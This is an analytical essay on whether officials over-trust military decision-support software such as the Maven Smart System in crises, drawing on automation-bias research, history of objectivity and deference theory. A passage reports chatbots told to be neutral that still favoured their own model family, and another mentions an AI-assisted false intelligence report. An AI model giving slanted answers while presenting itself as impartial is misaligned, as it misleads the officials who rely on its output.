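# Deference to Machines Seen as Objective in Crisis Decisions Made on Biased or Incomplete Data

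## The claim, and the systems it is about

Governments use software to work out what other governments are doing. A program may count the vehicles at a border depot, flag a ship that has left its usual route, or estimate the probability of an uprising. Such a program is a *decision support system*, which is software that gathers or analyses data and gives people an estimate, warning or recommendation, but leaves the decision to them.

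Officials may take a machine's report to be more precise and less partial than a colleague's, because a machine has no career to protect and doesn't get angry. They may then rely on the report more than the machine's record justifies. If the underlying data are outdated, lopsided or missing, this excessive trust can lead officials to misjudge an adversary. The stakes are highest in a *crisis*, a confrontation between states in which leaders see a high risk of war and little time to decide.

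In *Computer says, “war”*, Erskine and Miller (2026) distinguish this problem from automated self-defence, where an automatic reply to a cyber attack, or a clash between unmanned submarines, could begin a war that nobody chose. With decision support, a person has to read the report, believe it and decide to act.

### The kinds of system

The most familiar kind is the early-warning system. Operators use radars and satellites to detect missile launches, and analysts use slower systems to look for preparations for war, such as unusual troop movements. Benjamin Zala, a scholar of nuclear politics, contributed a brief on the subject to Erskine's *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, a collection of policy advice for the Australian government. Zala distinguishes the danger of letting a machine launch a weapon from the danger of letting it inform the people who might launch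 one. His main example of the second danger is early-warning assessments.

Data-fusion and targeting systems combine many streams of information on one screen. The best documented is the US military's Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, a program the Pentagon founded in 2017 to sort through drone footage that it had too few analysts to watch. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested. The data company Palantir took over and still builds the system. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, the American command for the Middle East fed Maven from 179 data sources in 2024, and the number has since grown. Computer-vision software searches satellite images and drone video for likely targets and draws a yellow box around each one on the user's screen. A person checks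 the label. The user can then choose a target, compare the available aircraft or missiles by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack and follow the result without leaving the program.

These systems are attractive because they save time and staff. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, recalled that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time assembling data. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had drawn on more than 2,000. CSIS adds that Maven can speed up targeting without any loss of rigour, but its figures cover speed and staffing, not how often the labels are right.

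Forecasting models go further and estimate what has not happened yet. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) lists one that the contractor Leidos advertises as forecasting political instability and social tension up to five years ahead. Erskine and Miller cite reports that contractors working with US special forces tested a tool for predicting Taliban attacks. Probasco and colleagues are wary of all such models. Weather forecasts are reliable only about a week ahead, even though forecasters have dense measurements and well-understood physics. Nobody has comparable data or theory for predicting a foreign government's intentions.

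Other systems are chatbots built on large language models, which are programs trained on enormous quantities of text to produce text. Fortune (2024) reported that thousands of analysts across the 18 US intelligence agencies were using Osiris, a CIA chatbot that summarises publicly and commercially available material. The CIA has also built a chatbot that lets analysts converse with simulated foreign leaders, according to Nover's *Can the CIA’s AI chatbot get inside the minds of world leaders?* OODA Loop's *Generative AI is learning to spy for the US military* summarises an experiment in which Marines on a Pacific deployment used another chatbot to sort foreign intelligence and alert their superiors to local threats.

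These kinds of system overlap in practice. Maven now includes language models, and Sean Batir, a former technical chief of the programme, has said that they can help analysts interpret what an adversary intends. But CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, advises militaries to reserve such questions for human judgment.

### How far they had spread by late 2026

Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, about 50,000 by January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, growth that a senior Pentagon official attributed partly to the war with Iran (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). By March, every US combatant command, the headquarters that direct American operations around the world, already used it (Bloomberg Government 2026, *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven*). The Pentagon has since been extending it to logistics,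 supply and budgeting (Defense One 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). From 1 October the Marine Corps opened accounts to authorised staff at every level of the commands it covers (Vincent 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). Chatbots have spread further, with 1.7 million users on the Pentagon's own portal for them by the end of August in a workforce of about 3 million, by the department's count (Fortune 2026). Training is catching up, and in early 2026 the Army's instructors set out to write a standard eight-hour course for Maven operators (U.S. Army, *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training*). It has also become harder to find out who is responsible for the system. The office that runs it took the name Super Intelligence Office after a presidential order in September, and in November its spokespeople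 would not confirm who directs the Maven programme (Vincent 2026, *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*).

Most of the publicly available figures are American, but other countries are also interested in these systems. Probasco and colleagues found Chinese requests for software to support battalion commanders, a Japanese goal of using AI to make decisions faster by 2027, and a French product that combines war games with machine learning.

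User counts show how many people have access to a system, but not how often its reports change anyone's mind. The most impressive numbers come from a war already under way. Harper quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Choosing targets in a war is a different task from deciding whether to start one. Erskine and Miller hold that AI already contributes indirectly to the decision to start a war, through the collection and analysis of intelligence, and they predict that more direct use is "imminent and inevitable". For now, then, AI influences that decision mainly through ordinary intelligence reports.

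### From sensor to decision

Suppose a satellite photographs a military depot near a disputed border. The case is invented, but the steps are typical. The people who matter at this point are the collection managers, who chose that depot over other places, and whoever keeps the older records, such as maps and lists of units, that analysts will compare with the new picture.

The image goes to a *model*, here a program that uses many numerical settings to turn an input into an estimate. In older systems, experts often chose these settings by hand. In a machine-learning system, they come from *training data*, examples such as thousands of pictures in which people have marked the trucks. Engineers use a procedure to adjust the settings until the model's answers match the marks, then apply the model to pictures that nobody has marked. How well the model works depends on how closely the new pictures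 resemble the old ones. Probasco and colleagues note that a model trained to find flooded buildings in images of Houston would not necessarily do well in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different.

The model marks forty trucks in the depot image, where there were twelve last week. It gives each mark a *confidence score*, which is the system's estimate of how likely its output is to be right, given the data it was fed. If engineers have tuned the scores well, about 91 of every 100 objects that score 0.91 will turn out to be trucks, at least while conditions stay like those in the training data. The scores have no bearing on why the trucks are there.

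Answering that question is an analyst's job. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (Pfaff, 2026), an article in the CIA's journal, describes the core of that job as sensemaking, which means forming hypotheses, weighing rival interpretations, judging confidence and bringing disagreement into the open. Our analyst might consider whether the activity is an exercise, a delivery or an attack, and write that it is consistent with preparations to move forces. A chatbot may have summarised the background reading or drafted that sentence.

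Next, a staff officer or intelligence briefer condenses the analyst's page and thirty others into something a busy person can absorb. The summary may leave out the score, or keep it without its explanation, so that 0.91 for "truck" becomes high confidence in "preparations". It may also leave out the *provenance*, the record of where the information came from, how old it is and what was done to it. The line then reaches a commander, a defence minister or a head of government, who decides.

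The term "officials" covers people who encounter the software in different ways. A commander using Maven sees the yellow boxes. A president may hear one sentence from a trusted adviser without knowing that software contributed to it. In that case, the president can't be in awe of the computer. If anyone trusted the software too much, it was someone lower down, and the result looked to the president like ordinary human advice.

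The wording of a forecast matters each time it is passed on. Probasco and colleagues compare two ways of presenting one. A screen might show "there is a 90% chance of an uprising", or it might show that in 90 percent of past cases with the same warning signs, unrest followed within a given number of weeks. The short version sounds like a fact about the future, while the longer one prompts readers to ask which past cases were used and whether the current one is like them.

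### The argument in five premises

Laid out in full, the argument runs:

1. Officials see machine output as more precise or less partial than human judgment.
2. They therefore give it more weight than it has earned.
3. Data about crises are biased or incomplete in ways the output does not show.
4. A crisis weakens the checks that would catch the fault.
5. The resulting errors lead states to act on wrong estimates of each other.

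*Perceived objectivity* is the belief that a source is free of the partiality, mood and error expected of people, whether or not it is. *Precision* means that a source's estimates vary little, even if they are wrong, like a clock that always runs exactly ten minutes fast. *Deference* is adopting a source's judgment in place of one's own because of what one believes the source to be. *Biased* data err in a consistent direction, so collecting more of the same doesn't correct the error. *Incomplete* data lack relevant cases or facts. A *miscalculation* is a choice based on a wrong estimate of an adversary's intentions, capabilities or likely response, which a correct estimate would have prevented.

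Any of the five can fail while the others hold. People differ, for example, in how far they believe machines are objective. Probasco and colleagues reproduce a Russian text whose author expects AI to ensure "near-absolute impartiality in political and military decisions". But Fortune reported in 2024 that Nand Mulchandani, then the CIA's chief technology officer, thought generative AI was best treated as a "crazy, drunk friend". Both remarks are about AI in general, and neither shows what an official does when given a particular report.

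Showing that officials follow machines is also not enough to establish the claim. If a system is right more often than the analyst, following it is sensible, so "more weight than it has earned" has to mean more than its track record supports. The claim could fail in other ways too. The data might be sound, or the display might show the gaps plainly, though this is not always so. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes out-of-date maps that US Central Command linked to the strike on a school in Minab. A crisis might also bring more scrutiny instead of less. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) revealed that in 2026 the US military came close to boarding a Chinese ship over a false report that AI had helped to produce, but did not board it. Finally, leaders may act for reasons unrelated to any estimate.

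Researchers also disagree about whether AI would make crisis decisions better or worse. CSET warns that badly trained or misapplied systems could feed bad information into decisions and lead to unintended escalation. Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes, in another brief from Erskine's collection, argue that AI could help leaders in a nuclear crisis notice that the other side is acting out of fear. They rely on theory and on thought experiments about past crises, such as the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, so they show only that this is possible. Still, their argument rightly compares AI with unaided human judgment, since a flawed machine report does harm only if people would have judged better from the same data without it.

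A chain of five premises is also weaker than its weakest link. The probability that all five hold in a given crisis is the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on down the list:

P(all five) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × P(4 | 1, 2, 3) × P(5 | 1, 2, 3, 4)

No factor can exceed one, so the product can't be larger than the smallest factor, and it is smaller unless all the others equal one. With a generous 0.9 at every step, the product is 0.59. With 0.8, it is 0.33. These numbers are only for illustration, since nobody has measured the real ones. A low figure wouldn't make the danger negligible. If the full chain occurred in one crisis out of a hundred, and crises were independent, there would be about an 18 percent chance of it occurring at least once in twenty crises.

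The multiplication applies to only one route to disaster. Officials might also over-rely on a machine because they are tired, because procedure requires it, or because it has been right every time so far, without ever thinking of it as impartial. The faulty data would then cause the same damage, but a remedy aimed at the belief that machines are objective, such as teaching officials that algorithms have biases too, would not address the cause.

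## What people mean when they call a machine objective

Officials who see machine output as more precise or less partial than human judgment would probably call the machine objective. That word has at least four meanings: impartial, rule-following, precise and accurate. An impartial source has no stake in the answer. A rule-following source gives the same output whenever it receives the same input. An accurate source gives estimates close to the truth, which a precise source may not do. An official deciding whether troops at a border mean war needs accuracy. But accuracy is hard to check before the event, while impartiality, consistency and precision are easier to see, so officials may be tempted to treat them as evidence of accuracy.

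### Precise but wrong

Engineers at the contractor Perkin-Elmer shaped the Hubble Space Telescope's main mirror, a glass disc 2.4 metres across, by repeatedly testing its surface with light and an optical device called a null corrector, then polishing away any errors the test revealed. NASA's *The Hubble Space Telescope Optical Systems Failure Report* (1990) traced the telescope's blurred pictures to the null corrector, in which a lens was 1.3 millimetres out of place.

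The null corrector used to test the Hubble telescope's mirror had no stake in the result. It was also consistent. Investigators found it in 1990 in essentially the condition in which Perkin-Elmer had used it, and its misplaced lens accounted in detail for the telescope's blurred images. It was precise enough to guide polishing to a small fraction of a wavelength of light. But because the lens was misplaced, the engineers carefully polished the mirror into the wrong shape, with an error ten times the permitted amount. Testing again with the same device could not have exposed the mistake, because each test would have had the same error.

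Two other instruments did expose the error, but staff dismissed both results because they said those instruments must be flawed. NASA had accepted a manufacturing plan that relied on the null corrector alone to check the surface to the required precision, so it was easy to blame any conflicting reading on the other instrument. Worries about cost and schedule also discouraged independent checks, so respect for precision was not the only cause.

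A chatbot has less claim to be called objective than the null corrector did, because its training can give it a slant. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) tested whether chatbots instructed to be neutral and unbiased favoured OpenAI's GPT or Google's Gemini. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means no preference, ChatGPT's preference for GPT averaged 0.835 when the instructions correctly named it as ChatGPT. When they named it as Gemini, the score dropped to 0.009, an almost total preference for Gemini. Google's model scored 0.987 in favour of Gemini when correctly named, and close to neutral when named as ChatGPT. Newer models may behave differently, and a preference between chatbots has no bearing on decisions about war and peace. But telling these models to be neutral didn't make them impartial, since their preferences changed with the name they were given.

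Chatbots are also weak at following rules. Most pick each word partly at random from the more likely candidates, so the same question can produce different answers. Operators can switch the randomness off, but the phrasing of a question still affects the answer. *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), a study of how people of different genders see ChatGPT, found that ChatGPT gave generic answers to neutral prompts and richer, more identity-specific ones to prompts that mentioned gender.

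A user could learn something about a chatbot's precision by asking it ten times for the probability of an attack and seeing how much the answers vary, but someone who asks once gets a single fluent paragraph with no hint of that variation. The accuracy of the answers depends on the question and can be determined only from a record of past answers to similar questions.

### Why impersonal procedure carries authority

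The idea that a machine deserves trust because it lacks judgment is fairly recent. *The Image of Objectivity* (Daston and Galison, 1992) dates it to the mid-nineteenth century, using evidence from scientific atlases, the illustrated volumes that taught anatomists what a typical liver looks like and botanists what to look for in a flower. Earlier atlas makers were proud of their judgment. They picked or composed a typical specimen and believed that a true picture depended on their experience in doing so.

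Scientists came to worry that their hopes and theories would creep into their drawings, so they turned to photographs and self-recording instruments. Daston and Galison call the ideal behind this change "mechanical objectivity". The machine's attraction was "freedom from will". It had no favourite theory to bend a picture towards, and it did not get tired or careless. Scientists had come to see interference with the image as a moral failing, so a device incapable of it looked almost virtuous.

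In this history, objectivity and accuracy are different aims that could conflict. The earlier atlas makers cared intensely about accuracy without being objective in the mechanical sense. With machine-made pictures, the later atlas makers still had to choose which specimen to show and from which angle, and those choices made them very anxious. According to *Picturing Objectivity* (2006), scientists in the twentieth century came to want interpretation and expertise back. The satellite picture of the depot also depended on human choice, since a person decided where to point the camera.

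Daston and Galison describe scientists who distrusted themselves, but the historian Theodore Porter is more interested in officials whom other people distrust. *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (Porter, 1996) restates the argument of the 1995 book *Trust in Numbers* that people insist on numbers and impersonal rules in response to distrust, and that they insist most strongly when others are in a position to attack their judgment.

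Porter's best example is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and waterways. A 1936 law required the Corps to find that the benefits of a flood-control project exceeded its costs. For a while it could be relaxed about the calculations, since the congressmen who oversaw it wanted projects for their own districts. Then electricity companies and railways, which saw public dams and canals as unfair competition, began sending representatives to the hearings to demand to know how the Corps had estimated freight traffic and what interest rate it had assumed. The Corps usually won, but it had to explain its methods in more and more detail.

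The Corps had worse trouble with a rival agency, the Bureau of Reclamation. Both wanted to build a large dam on the Kings River in California, but their methods of calculating benefits gave contradictory results. Congress backed the Corps and President Roosevelt backed the Bureau. The quarrel went on for more than a decade, and officials concluded from it that every agency should use the same method. A shared method would end the contradictions, but its answers could still be wrong. Porter describes the authority of such calculations as "power grounded in a presumption of impotence", meaning that people accept the economist's figure because they assume the economist had no freedom to choose it.

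Applied to a crisis, Porter's account suggests that people might defer to machines without trusting them. A defence official who expects a hostile inquiry might follow a program's estimate because it will be easier to justify afterwards than a hunch, whether or not the official thinks it is more likely to be right.

Intelligence agencies don't fit this account well, because they face plenty of criticism yet have often avoided numbers. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) cites a 2015 memorandum in which the US Defense Intelligence Agency refused to condone using percentages to express likelihood in its products. One explanation the paper discusses is self-protection, since an analyst can reinterpret "likely" after the event but not "70 percent".

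The two patterns may be connected. An analyst who estimates a figure from experience is responsible for it, but if a fixed procedure produces the figure, some of that responsibility shifts to the procedure. A program's estimate could therefore appeal to people who avoid giving their own. This is conjecture, but it would explain why an agency might distrust percentages from its staff and welcome them from software.

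### The machine heuristic and the expectation of perfection

Psychologists look for the source of trust in the individual rather than the institution. In 2008, the communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar proposed that people have a *machine heuristic*, a mental rule of thumb about machines that cues such as a robotic voice or an "automated" label can trigger. Waddell (2025), in *The Effects of AI Attribution, Source Priming, and Story Topic*, quotes the original wording for news: if a machine chose the story, it must be "objective in its selection and free from ideological bias". Later versions of the heuristic extend beyond impartiality to include security, precision and accuracy.

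Sundar's group tested the machine heuristic with 160 people who were making airline reservations. *Machine Heuristic* (2019) reports that they were more likely to reveal their credit card details to a machine agent than to a human one. According to Penn State's *People more likely to trust machines than humans with their private information*, this preference was much stronger among people who believed in the heuristic, and the kind of agent made no difference to those who didn't. The heuristic therefore isn't universal, and an experiment that reports only the average reaction to a machine will mix believers with sceptics. Trusting a machine with a credit card number is also different from trusting its assessment of a foreign army.

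People hold unflattering beliefs about machines too. *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?* (Molina and Sundar, 2022) distinguishes a positive version of the heuristic, that machines are more accurate and precise than humans, from a negative version, that they can't make nuanced subjective judgments. *Machine heuristic* (Yang and Sundar, 2024) develops a scale to measure the belief using both kinds of description, with labels for machines that include "fair" and "rigid". An official could easily hold both beliefs, and trust software to count trucks while doubting that it can tell why they are there. The danger would then lie mostly in tasks that look like counting but require interpretation.

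In a more recent experiment, participants looked at mock training pictures for a system that recognises emotions. Every happy face was white and every unhappy face was Black. The researchers thought people would easily notice the problem when shown the data, but, as Sundar recounts in the local news story *PSU study people trust AI more than they should*, "they didn't think twice about it". Sundar blames the machine heuristic. Participants may also have missed the pattern because, by Sundar's own account, they were attending to whether the system could tell happy from sad.

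The psychologist Mary Dzindolet and colleagues described a different expectation in the early 2000s, that automation will be nearly perfect. In their experiments, people searched photographs of terrain for a camouflaged soldier with the help of an automated aid, which they initially assumed was reliable. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable aids unless the experimenters explained why an aid might err.

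This expectation concerns accuracy, and one visible mistake can destroy it. People may then ignore a machine that is better than they are. A belief in the machine's impartiality can survive the same mistake, because a program can be wrong without favoring anyone. In early warning, though, attacks are rare, so officials seldom learn for certain whether a system's estimates were right, and an inflated belief in its accuracy could last for years.

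### What people say they believe

Surveys give a rough idea of how common these beliefs are. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) surveyed 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and 702 young members of the public who had attended university. They asked both groups whether AI is more accurate than humans. Agreement exceeded disagreement by 26.6 percentage points among the public, while disagreement exceeded agreement by 6.9 points among the cadets.

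By the same measure, the cadets were more excited about AI than the public (+79.5 against +61.6) and far less inclined to call it sinister (−32.8 against +6.9), although they also worried more about its dangers. On a general index of trust in AI, the two groups scored almost the same (0.61 for the cadets and 0.59 for the public). So a person can like AI, want to use it and still doubt that it is more accurate than a human. A question about "trust in AI" would not have revealed the disagreement about accuracy.

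Kahn and colleagues lean towards crediting military education for the cadets' caution, partly because the cadets also followed wrong AI advice less often in the accompanying experiment. But the cadets and the public sample differed in other ways. The public sample answered in 2022, as part of a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries described in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023). The cadets answered in May 2025, after two and a half years in which many people had seen ChatGPT make things up. Kahn and colleagues argue that the average person's knowledge of AI had not changed enough to invalidate the comparison, but opinions about its accuracy could have shifted even so. The cadets were also mostly men (72 percent, against 43 percent of the public sample), and all of them were at one American institution.

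Neither group consisted of the analysts, commanders or ministers who would handle a crisis. The question was also very general. On reading "more accurate than humans", one person might think of arithmetic and another of medical diagnosis, and neither task has much to do with guessing a rival government's plans.

Findings on whether people see AI as neutral are mixed. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), a paper about people who take advice from chatbots, cites several findings that suggest they do. In one study, people who considered AI support for medical decisions described the systems as "objective, secure and impartial", even when those systems reproduced biases in their training data. In another, people thought that bad intentions and self-interest played a smaller part in algorithmic decisions than in human ones. The paper also suggests that chatbots in particular might seem neutral because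 they write in an encyclopedic tone and often refer to "studies" or "research". That is plausible, but these two studies concern algorithms and decision support, so they don't show how much a chatbot's tone adds to the impression of neutrality.

Users don't all get the same impression, however. Participants of all genders in *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* had similar views of ChatGPT's accuracy, and most felt able to judge it on subjects they knew, but they disagreed about bias. Non-binary and transgender participants noticed condescending and stereotyped answers, women pointed to emotional and traditional portrayals of women, and men had fewer complaints and reported more trust. People seem to notice a slant more readily when it concerns them. If that holds for intelligence work, a group of officials from one country may struggle to notice a slant in how a program describes their adversary.

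### Do precise figures create false confidence?

Machine output may also impress people because it looks precise. Intelligence professionals have long had a similar worry that percentages make a guess look like science. Friedman and colleagues call this the "illusions of rigor" argument and tested it on national security professionals.

In the first experiment, officers and officials on an advanced military course read about a proposed hostage rescue, drone strike or aid mission. Half read estimates in words, such as "likely", and half read percentages, such as 65 percent. Everyone then rated, on seven-point scales, how strongly they supported acting and how strongly they supported waiting for more information. If precise figures create false confidence, the people who saw percentages should have been more supportive of acting, or at least less supportive of waiting.

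In a sample of 199 students at a second military college, average support for the rescue was 5.33 with words and 4.52 with percentages, while average support for waiting was 3.14 with words and 4.11 with percentages. A group of 1,458 members of the public, recruited online, was also less willing to act when shown numbers.

In the main sample of 208 professionals, percentages reduced support by only 0.10 points across all scenarios, a difference well within chance (p = 0.49). Only one of the nine versions they read, a rescue with middling odds, showed a statistically significant drop. The 199 students read only that version. So the evidence that numbers make professionals more cautious about acting comes largely from one scenario. The evidence against the opposite effect is broader, since no scenario showed a consistent increase in support.

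The percentages may also have described a riskier mission. Friedman and colleagues replaced each phrase with a figure near the middle of its band on a seven-step scale, which would make "unlikely" 35 percent. But in an earlier analysis of how people use such words, which they cite for another purpose, "unlikely" meant about 16 percent. An officer who read that civilian casualties were "unlikely" could have pictured a safer raid than one who read the number. The people who got words also saw the whole scale printed below the story, which may have narrowed the gap. Friedman and colleagues leave open whether the extra caution came from more careful thought about risk or from a dislike of deciding by numbers.

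Their second experiment found false confidence in a different place. The 208 officials and another 1,561 members of the public estimated the chances that various statements about world affairs were true, some using percentages and others using words. The researchers scored each answer by its squared error. A probability of *p* scores (1 − *p*)² if the statement is true and *p*² if it is false, so lower scores are better. A wrong answer given with 95 percent confidence scores 0.90, while one given with 70 percent confidence scores 0.49.

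The officials who used percentages scored 14 percent worse than those who used words. Their estimates were on average 26 points away from 50 percent, compared with 19 for those who used words, and this excess certainty accounted for the whole gap. The size of the gap depends on how one translates the words into numbers, and two other translations cut it to 6 and 8 percent. The gap also came mostly from the weakest forecasters. Among officials who scored better than the median, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Training may help. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025), a study of 1,894 national security officials, found that two minutes of training significantly improved their performance.

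In these experiments, precise figures made the people who produced them overconfident, but not the people who read them. This weakens one version of the claim about machines, in which an official sees "91 percent" on a screen and stops asking questions because the figure is so precise. Overconfidence is more plausible at an earlier stage, when an analyst has to turn a vague machine report into a probability for someone else to read.

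But the estimates in the stories came from human analysts, and both versions included an explicit caveat that the analysts' judgments were subjective and based on incomplete information. A confidence score on a screen may carry no such warning. If officials give machine figures too much weight, the experiments suggest that this is due more to their beliefs about the source than to the format of the number. A direct test would show every officer the same 65 percent estimate, tell half that it came from an analyst and half that it came from software, and omit the caveat for some officers in each group.

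## What deference is, and when it is warranted

An officer defers to software, at least in part, when they give a 65 percent estimate more weight after learning that software produced it. The change counts as deference because it comes from a belief about the source. If a program marks forty trucks in a satellite picture and an analyst then counts forty for herself, she agrees with the program but hasn't deferred to it.

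Trust and reliance can look much like deference from outside. Suppose the analyst would have guessed twenty-five and the program counted forty. She may *trust* the program, which is an attitude and need not lead to any action. She may *rely* on it, which means using it, for instance to decide where to send a drone for a closer look, and she can still check its count. She *defers* if she drops her own estimate and writes forty because the program counted forty.

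*Automation bias* is relying on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants. Identifying it therefore requires knowing how often the system is right, as well as whether people accept its output. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the system didn't alert them. The analyst would make the first kind by reporting crates as trucks, and the second by overlooking a missile launcher that the program had failed to mark. A civilian example is the British Post Office, whose faulty accounting software led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters. Despite substantial evidence that the software's figures were wrong, people accepted them and believed that hundreds of sub-postmasters were thieves.

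People also follow machines because they have orders to. When a US Navy F/A-18 takes off from an aircraft carrier by catapult, the pilot keeps both hands off the control stick and the flight computer sets the plane's angle. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) quotes the flight manual, which tells pilots to "attempt to remain out of the loop" while watching closely. A pilot can obey that rule without any opinion about the computer. The rule is also sound, because manual corrections make a crash more likely. The Navy can know this because launches are frequent, similar and brief.

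Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for the Patriot air-defence system. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot was involved in three friendly-fire incidents, two of which killed a total of three people. But in some of these incidents the system was in a semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the shot at a wrongly identified target, so orders to use the automatic mode can't fully explain what happened. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita also point to rote training and to Patriot's good reputation from the 1991 Gulf War, so a habit of obedience may have become deference.

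Finally, an official may cite a machine's output to justify a decision already made. A minister who has decided to mobilise can show the cabinet the count of forty trucks even though it had no influence on the decision.

One way to separate these cases is to imagine changing a single fact in each. If the program had counted twelve trucks, the minister looking for cover would have mobilised anyway. If the standing order disappeared, the merely obedient operator would stop following the system. If the analyst would return to her own figure of twenty-five on learning that the figure of forty came from a junior colleague, she had been deferring to the machine. Records of a real crisis rarely show what people would have done if the facts were different, and one person can have several of these motives at once.

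### Experts and gurus

Deferring is often the sensible thing to do. The philosopher Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, sets out what complete deference would involve, using a weather forecaster. If the forecaster's probability of rain is 60 percent, then mine should be 60 percent too, and likewise for whatever other probability the forecaster might have. Elga calls an adviser treated in this way an *expert*. For any claim H,

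P(H | the adviser's probabilities are P′) = P′(H)

Here P stands for my own probabilities, and the upright bar means "given that". Treating someone as an expert involves deferring both to their information, which must include everything relevant that I know, and to their judgment, which is how they form opinions from that information. A weather forecaster may be well informed but judge badly because they are drunk, or may be sober but not know that I have been secretly seeding the clouds.

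In the cloud-seeding case I shouldn't copy the forecaster's 5 percent, but I shouldn't ignore it either. I should adopt the probability the forecaster would have after learning what I know. Elga calls an adviser treated in this way a *guru*, and if X is my extra information, the rule becomes

P(H | the adviser's probabilities are P′) = P′(H | X)

An official can defer to a program's estimate and still adjust it for information the program lacked. Suppose a program puts the chance that troops at a border are preparing to attack at 60 percent. The official knows that the other government has announced an exercise, but the program has no data on the announcement. Suppose also that such an announcement is three times as likely if the troops are only exercising as it is if they mean to attack. The program's estimate gives odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1, in favor of an attack. Dividing by three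 gives 0.5 to 1, a probability of about 33 percent. If the program had already taken the announcement into account, this correction would count it twice, so the official needs to know what information the program used.

Elga thinks complete deference is rarely reasonable, even in this amended form. If my forecaster became confident that it would rain eggplants tomorrow, I would conclude that the forecaster had gone mad. I should also be less than certain that I can pick good advisers.

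Most real deference should therefore be partial, but that does not justify favouring one's own judgment. Elga argues that if I consider an adviser as good as I am at judging some kind of claim, I should give the adviser's conclusion the same weight as my own. Otherwise I could decide that I was the better judge merely by noting each disagreement and assuming that the adviser had made most of the mistakes. An officer who logs every conflict with a computer as a computer error will come to distrust it without learning anything about it. The engineers who dismissed the instruments that contradicted Hubble's null corrector made a similar mistake, although they favoured a device rather than their own judgment.

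### How much weight a machine deserves

Elga doesn't try to say how good any given adviser is. For numerical estimates, though, statistics can show how the right weight depends on the adviser's faults. Suppose the analyst's counts are right on average but scatter around the truth with a standard deviation of s_h, which is roughly the size of a typical miss. The machine's counts have a scatter of s_m, and they centre on a value that is wrong by b, the machine's bias. The analyst gives the machine's count a weight of w and her own the remaining 1 − w. If the two sets of errors are independent, the mean squared error of the combined estimate is

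MSE = w²(s_m² + b²) + (1 − w)²s_h²

Squaring the errors means that one large miss counts for more than several small ones. To find the weight that makes the total smallest, set its derivative with respect to w to zero, which gives w(s_m² + b²) = (1 − w)s_h², and therefore

w = s_h² / (s_h² + s_m² + b²)

As long as the analyst's own judgment has any value, w reaches 1 (complete deference) only if the machine has neither scatter nor bias. This agrees with Elga's view that complete deference is rarely right.

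Suppose the analyst's scatter is 4 trucks and the machine's is 1. If the machine has no bias, the best combined estimate gives its count a weight of 16/17, or 0.94. That estimate has a mean squared error just under 1, compared with 16 for the analyst alone, so she would be foolish to insist on her own count.

Now suppose that the machine also mistakes fuel tanks for trucks and counts six too many at every depot. The best weight for the machine falls to 16/53, or 0.30, and the squared error at that weight is about 11. An analyst who hasn't heard about the fuel tanks will keep giving the machine a weight of 0.94. Her squared error will be about 33, twice what she would get by ignoring the machine. If the bias were smaller than about 4.1 trucks, a weight of 0.94 would still give a smaller error than ignoring the machine.

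(If she knew that the machine always counted six too many, she could subtract six and go back to 0.94. The weight of 0.30 is for someone who knows that it tends to be wrong by about six but doesn't know in which direction.)

Repeated outputs reveal scatter but not bias. Ten pictures of the same depot might give counts of 39, 41, 40 and so on, so anyone can see that the machine is consistent. But all ten counts include the fuel tanks. Averaging a hundred such counts would cut the scatter from 1 to 0.1 and leave the error of six unchanged.

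To discover the bias, the analyst needs the true counts for some depots or a source with different faults. Her own counts are such a source, but they are so rough that she would need many of them. Even if the machine were unbiased, her count and the machine's would typically differ by about 4 trucks, so a gap of 6 at one depot is weak evidence of bias. The average gap over 25 depots would typically differ from zero by only about 0.8 trucks, so an average gap of 6 would stand out. It would still show only that either she or the machine was biased, and a crisis doesn't usually provide 25 comparable cases.

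The formula also assumes that the analyst is unbiased. If the six extra objects are inflatable decoys, they may fool her too. Her squared error is then large either way, but it is 52 if she relies on her own judgment and about 37 if she gives the machine a weight of 0.94. Whether deference does harm therefore depends on whether the person can contribute something that doesn't share the machine's fault.

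### Petrov and the satellite alarm

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a bunker south of Moscow. His job was to validate a new satellite network's warnings of an American missile attack. The Soviet Union already had radars that could give its leaders perhaps 15 minutes' warning, and it hoped the satellites would extend this to about 30. Relations with the United States were very bad that year, and the KGB was using a computer model to help it judge the danger of war.

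A siren went off and a screen showed the word "launch". According to the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*, the system rated the alert's reliability as "highest", then signalled four more launches. Petrov reported a malfunction. He decided that nobody starts a war with just five missiles, according to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000).

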